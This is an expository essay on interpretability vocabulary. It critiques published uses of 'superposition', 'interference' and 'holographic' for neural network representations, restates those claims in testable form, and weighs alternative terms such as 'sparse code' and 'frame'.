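Deleting parts of a network could test whether it is "holographic" only once the word was tied to specific predictions. The last of the four steps, restating a claim without its borrowed word, makes other claims testable in the same way. Some published sentences keep their full meaning when restated, but others lose nearly all of it.

### Sentences about superposition and interference

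*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, explains superposition as the idea that a layer of dimension n "may linearly represent many more than n features". This is feature superposition, and the explanation can replace the word. "Linearly" here describes how the features add up to the activation vector. It does not mean that a linear readout can recover them, and no linear readout can if two features, such as French and dog, share one number. To support the claim for a particular layer, one would have to show that a stated readout recovers more than n features.

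A claim about small image-recognition networks holds up less well. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) equate superposition with polysemanticity and then write, "The difference between these features packed in the same dimension is interference." Superposition and polysemanticity are not the same, since the rotated French and dog features make both neurons polysemantic without overlapping. The quoted sentence also gets interference backwards, since two identical features have an interference of 1, the maximum, on the scale that the paper goes on to define.

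They instead measured how closely two channels' activity matched across the positions in a picture. Each channel of an image network produces a grid of values, one for each position, and they compared these grids by their normalised dot products. Suppose a wheel channel and a tyre channel both have the values (1, 0, 1, 0) at four positions. Their score is 1 because they are active in the same places, even though each feature has its own channel and so their directions don't overlap.

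Hollard and colleagues conclude that designs such as MobileNetv3 scale poorly because they rely on interference. Stated without the borrowed word, their main evidence is that inserting a function that shrinks small activations relative to large ones lowered accuracy by nearly 50% in MobileNetv3 and by about 1% in a design called ConvNeXt. To attribute the loss to overlap between channels, they would have to show that the function reduces that overlap. By their measure, MobileNetv3's channels were mostly close to orthogonal without the function and more alike with it. A third design lost 42% with one method of rescaling activations and 4% with another, so the loss may have more to do with rescaling. A useful control would be a function that disturbs the activations just as much without favouring the large ones.

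The online explainer *Superposition in Large Language Models* describes feature superposition as "a form of information density that exceeds what classical linear algebra would predict". In linear algebra, a layer of width m has room for at most m orthogonal directions, and no linear readout can exactly recover more than m independent features. But there is no limit on the number of overlapping directions, so feature superposition doesn't exceed what linear algebra predicts.

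"Information density" is also misleading. The explainer's example is 1,000 concepts in 100 storage slots. If five concepts are present at a time, there are about 8 trillion possible combinations, and identifying one takes 43 bits. Even if each slot could only be on or off, 100 slots would already hold 100 bits. As Shi and colleagues point out, rearranging the feature directions doesn't increase the number of states a layer can distinguish.

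The explainer later gives the ordinary account from *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list from a few measurements. By its rule of thumb, 100 numbers are enough to recover about 22 of the 1,000 concepts at once. A checkable claim would therefore be that a layer of width 100 can represent 1,000 features if at most about 20 are present at a time and a suitable nonlinear method reads them out. The toy model that the explainer recommends for studying this can't confirm the claim, because it has no ReLU or other nonlinear step. When features are independent and have equal variance, the model's total error is never lower than that of a layer that stores 100 features and drops the other 900.

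### Sentences about holograms

A forum post, *are at least some large language models holographic memory*, calls the weights of the model behind ChatGPT "the superposition of all the texts in the training corpus", with the prompt as the reference beam. The comparison is to a holographic memory, so the weights should be a sum with a term for each text. They are a sum in a trivial sense, because the final weights are the starting weights plus every change made in training. But this is true of any network trained in steps, even one that learns nothing useful.

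The comparison needs the stronger claim that each text has its own term, and that subtracting the term would remove only that text. This claim usually fails, as an example with one weight shows. Suppose the weight starts at 0, two texts both favour the value 1, and each training step covers half the remaining distance. The first text adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.25. Subtracting the first text's 0.5 leaves 0.25, but training on the second text alone would have given 0.5. Each step depends on the earlier ones, whereas an outer product in a matrix memory depends only on its own key and value. A test of the claim would compare a model with one text's contribution subtracted to a model trained without that text.

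Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, uses "holographic" in a new sense. His "holographic encoding principle" is that training moves a network's weights along only a few directions overall, while the change in each weight matrix has nearly full rank. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. Xu trained small transformers on three arithmetic tasks modulo 97. When he kept only the 64 strongest outer products in each matrix's change from the start to the end of training, accuracy fell from about 99% to between 3% and 87%, depending on the model and the weight decay. He also saved the weights at many points during training and found the main directions in which they moved. Two to six of these directions were enough to recover 95% of the original accuracy.

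The second description, which Xu calls "dramatically compact", uses five directions, each containing a number for every weight it describes, so together they take about five times as many numbers as the weights themselves. A single direction, from the starting weights to the final ones, would reproduce any trained network exactly. Xu's result is therefore about the path that training took, and doesn't show that the network's knowledge fits into a few numbers.

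Without the word "holographic", the claim is that the weights of these small models moved mainly along a few directions, and that halving the rank of the change in each matrix does serious damage. A hologram behaves in nearly the opposite way, since a piece of it still shows the whole image, only less sharply. When Xu decomposed all the matrices together and removed some components, he found "no graceful degradation". Removing ten directions chosen for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and on the other tasks by less than 1, but removing any of the three main training directions ruined all three tasks. To call the storage holographic in the older sense, he would need to show that a random fragment of the weights can still do all three tasks, only less well. Xu warns that the principle may not hold for larger models trained on language.

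### What the replacement terms gain and lose

Authors could replace these words, but most of the alternatives come from mathematics or engineering and have their own problems.

An *overcomplete representation* has more feature directions than dimensions. The term replaces a metaphor with a count, but it doesn't imply that the features can be recovered. If the features for French and dog both have direction 1 in a layer of width 1, the representation is overcomplete, but nobody can tell the two features apart from it.

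In a layer of finite width, a *frame* is a set of directions such that every nonzero activation vector has a nonzero dot product with at least one of them. The three directions at 120° form a frame. The term points the reader to existing theorems, including the Welch bound on overlaps. But two orthogonal directions in a plane also form a frame, so the term doesn't imply overlap, and it has nothing to do with sparsity.

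*Sparse code* clearly links the idea to sparse coding and to the methods behind sparse autoencoders. But "sparse" describes the list of feature values, not the activation vector, which may have no zeros. The term can also suggest the wrong arrangement. Olah notes that others might use "sparse code" for the scheme with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, which he contrasts with superposition.

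*Compressed representation* correctly suggests that many values pass through fewer numbers. It also suggests a smaller file, but the number of bits depends on precision as well as width. A layer can also compress by discarding features, as the linear toy model did when it kept five out of twenty. Compressed sensing is a useful but incomplete comparison, because it normally assumes known feature directions. Klindt and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for a trained network and turn to sparse coding, which has to learn the directions as well.

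*Dense directional encoding* comes from a December 2024 blog post, *Superposition is just dense directional encoding*. The phrase avoids any hint of quantum physics and makes clear that directions matter. But the post defines superposition as "just the idea that direction encodes meaning", which is the linear representation hypothesis and holds equally well for orthogonal features. "Dense" is also a poor choice, since superposition normally depends on the features being sparse, and "dense code" already refers to schemes like Olah's sixteen codes on four neurons. The author suspects that better normalisation would make interference less of a problem, but giving every direction the same length doesn't change the angles between them, so more than m directions in m dimensions would still overlap. The author admits at the end that they may be missing something.

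*Cross-talk* is clearly better than "interference" when the author means an error in a reading. It doesn't cover overlaps in the weights or unwanted connections between layers, which need separate names. It also sounds harmful, so it fits poorly when the effect is helpful, as when "McCartney" helps the network read "Lennon".

*Distributed storage* is a modest replacement for "holographic". It implies that many parts are involved, but not that each part contains the whole. It doesn't specify whether the storage is redundant, and engineers already use the term for files spread over several computers.

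### Olah's attempt to repair "distributed"

In 2023, Olah split the ambiguous term "distributed representation" into two strategies, composition and superposition. His examples of coloured shapes come from Thorpe, who used them in 1989 to illustrate codes between "local" and "distributed". Olah argued that this single scale mixes the two strategies. The eight-neuron code, with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, uses composition, while the four-neuron code, with sixteen on-off patterns, uses superposition.

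With composition, a later neuron can respond to everything red using a single weight, and a network can represent a red triangle even if its training data contained none. The sixteen arbitrary patterns don't generally allow either, but they need half as many neurons. Olah objected to describing distributed representations as having the advantages of both strategies at once, because using patterns for one strategy leaves fewer for the other.

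Representing more features competes with letting them combine freely, because each combination needs its own pattern of neuron activity. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 patterns. If features can occur in any combination, there is room for only ten features. If at most two are ever present together, there is room for 44, which have 991 possible combinations, including none at all. If at most one is present, there is room for 1,023. Sparse features therefore allow a mixture of both strategies, in which colours share neurons with other colours and shapes with other shapes.

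Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition supports Olah's distinction. Under it, the eight-neuron scheme isn't in superposition, because the directions for colours and shapes are all orthogonal, but the four-neuron scheme is, except for the pattern of four zeros, which overlaps with no other pattern.

But this depends on what we count as a feature. If we count the sixteen coloured shapes as the features of the eight-neuron scheme, "red triangle" overlaps with "red square", because both activate the red neuron. When only one object is present, ReLU(red + triangle − 1) is 1 for a red triangle and 0 for everything else, so a simple readout recovers all sixteen features from eight neurons, and the same network is in superposition under this definition.

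A probe can't show which features to count. Olah gives the example of a layer with a separate neuron for each coloured shape. A linear probe for "red" would work there, although he wouldn't describe the layer as having a red feature. His distinction is useful only after the author has named the features.

### Whether to keep "superposition"

"Superposition" is short, and readers would still have to learn it for existing papers even if authors stopped using it. It also continues the connectionist use of the word for adding patterns in a network. That continuity is useful but can also mislead, because the older meaning includes the eight-neuron scheme that Olah excludes.

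One objection to the word "superposition" is that it hides the link to sparse coding, although researchers found the link anyway. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes superposition in visual data as a founding observation of computational neuroscience "under a different name". In 1996, Olshausen and Field used sparse coding to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images, and a search for "superposition" could easily miss their work. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) credits the superposition hypothesis with leading AI safety researchers to import compressed sensing and dictionary learning, which led to sparse autoencoders. We can't tell from this history whether a different name would have got them there sooner.

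Another objection is that the word "superposition" suggests quantum behaviour. Even specialists draw the parallel, as Zhu and colleagues do when they compare continuous thoughts to quantum states, but it is unknown how often this misleads readers. The blogger thinks the term probably deters newcomers. However, the post itself is confused because it treats superposition and the linear representation hypothesis as one idea, which has nothing to do with quantum physics.

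That makes the post better evidence for a third objection, that the word covers several distinct claims. Hollard and colleagues use it for polysemanticity, and the forum post uses it for a sum of texts in the weights. This is a serious problem, but a new name might not solve it. "Monosemantic", the interpretability term for a unit with a single meaning, isn't borrowed from physics but has the same problem, because a unit can meet one criterion for it and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use, including whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role.

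It therefore seems better to expand "superposition" to "feature superposition" and state the number of features, the width, the readout and the error. For the layer of width 1 in which French and dog each occur in 5% of texts, "the features are in superposition" would become "a ReLU readout recovers two features from one number, each with an R² of about 0.947".
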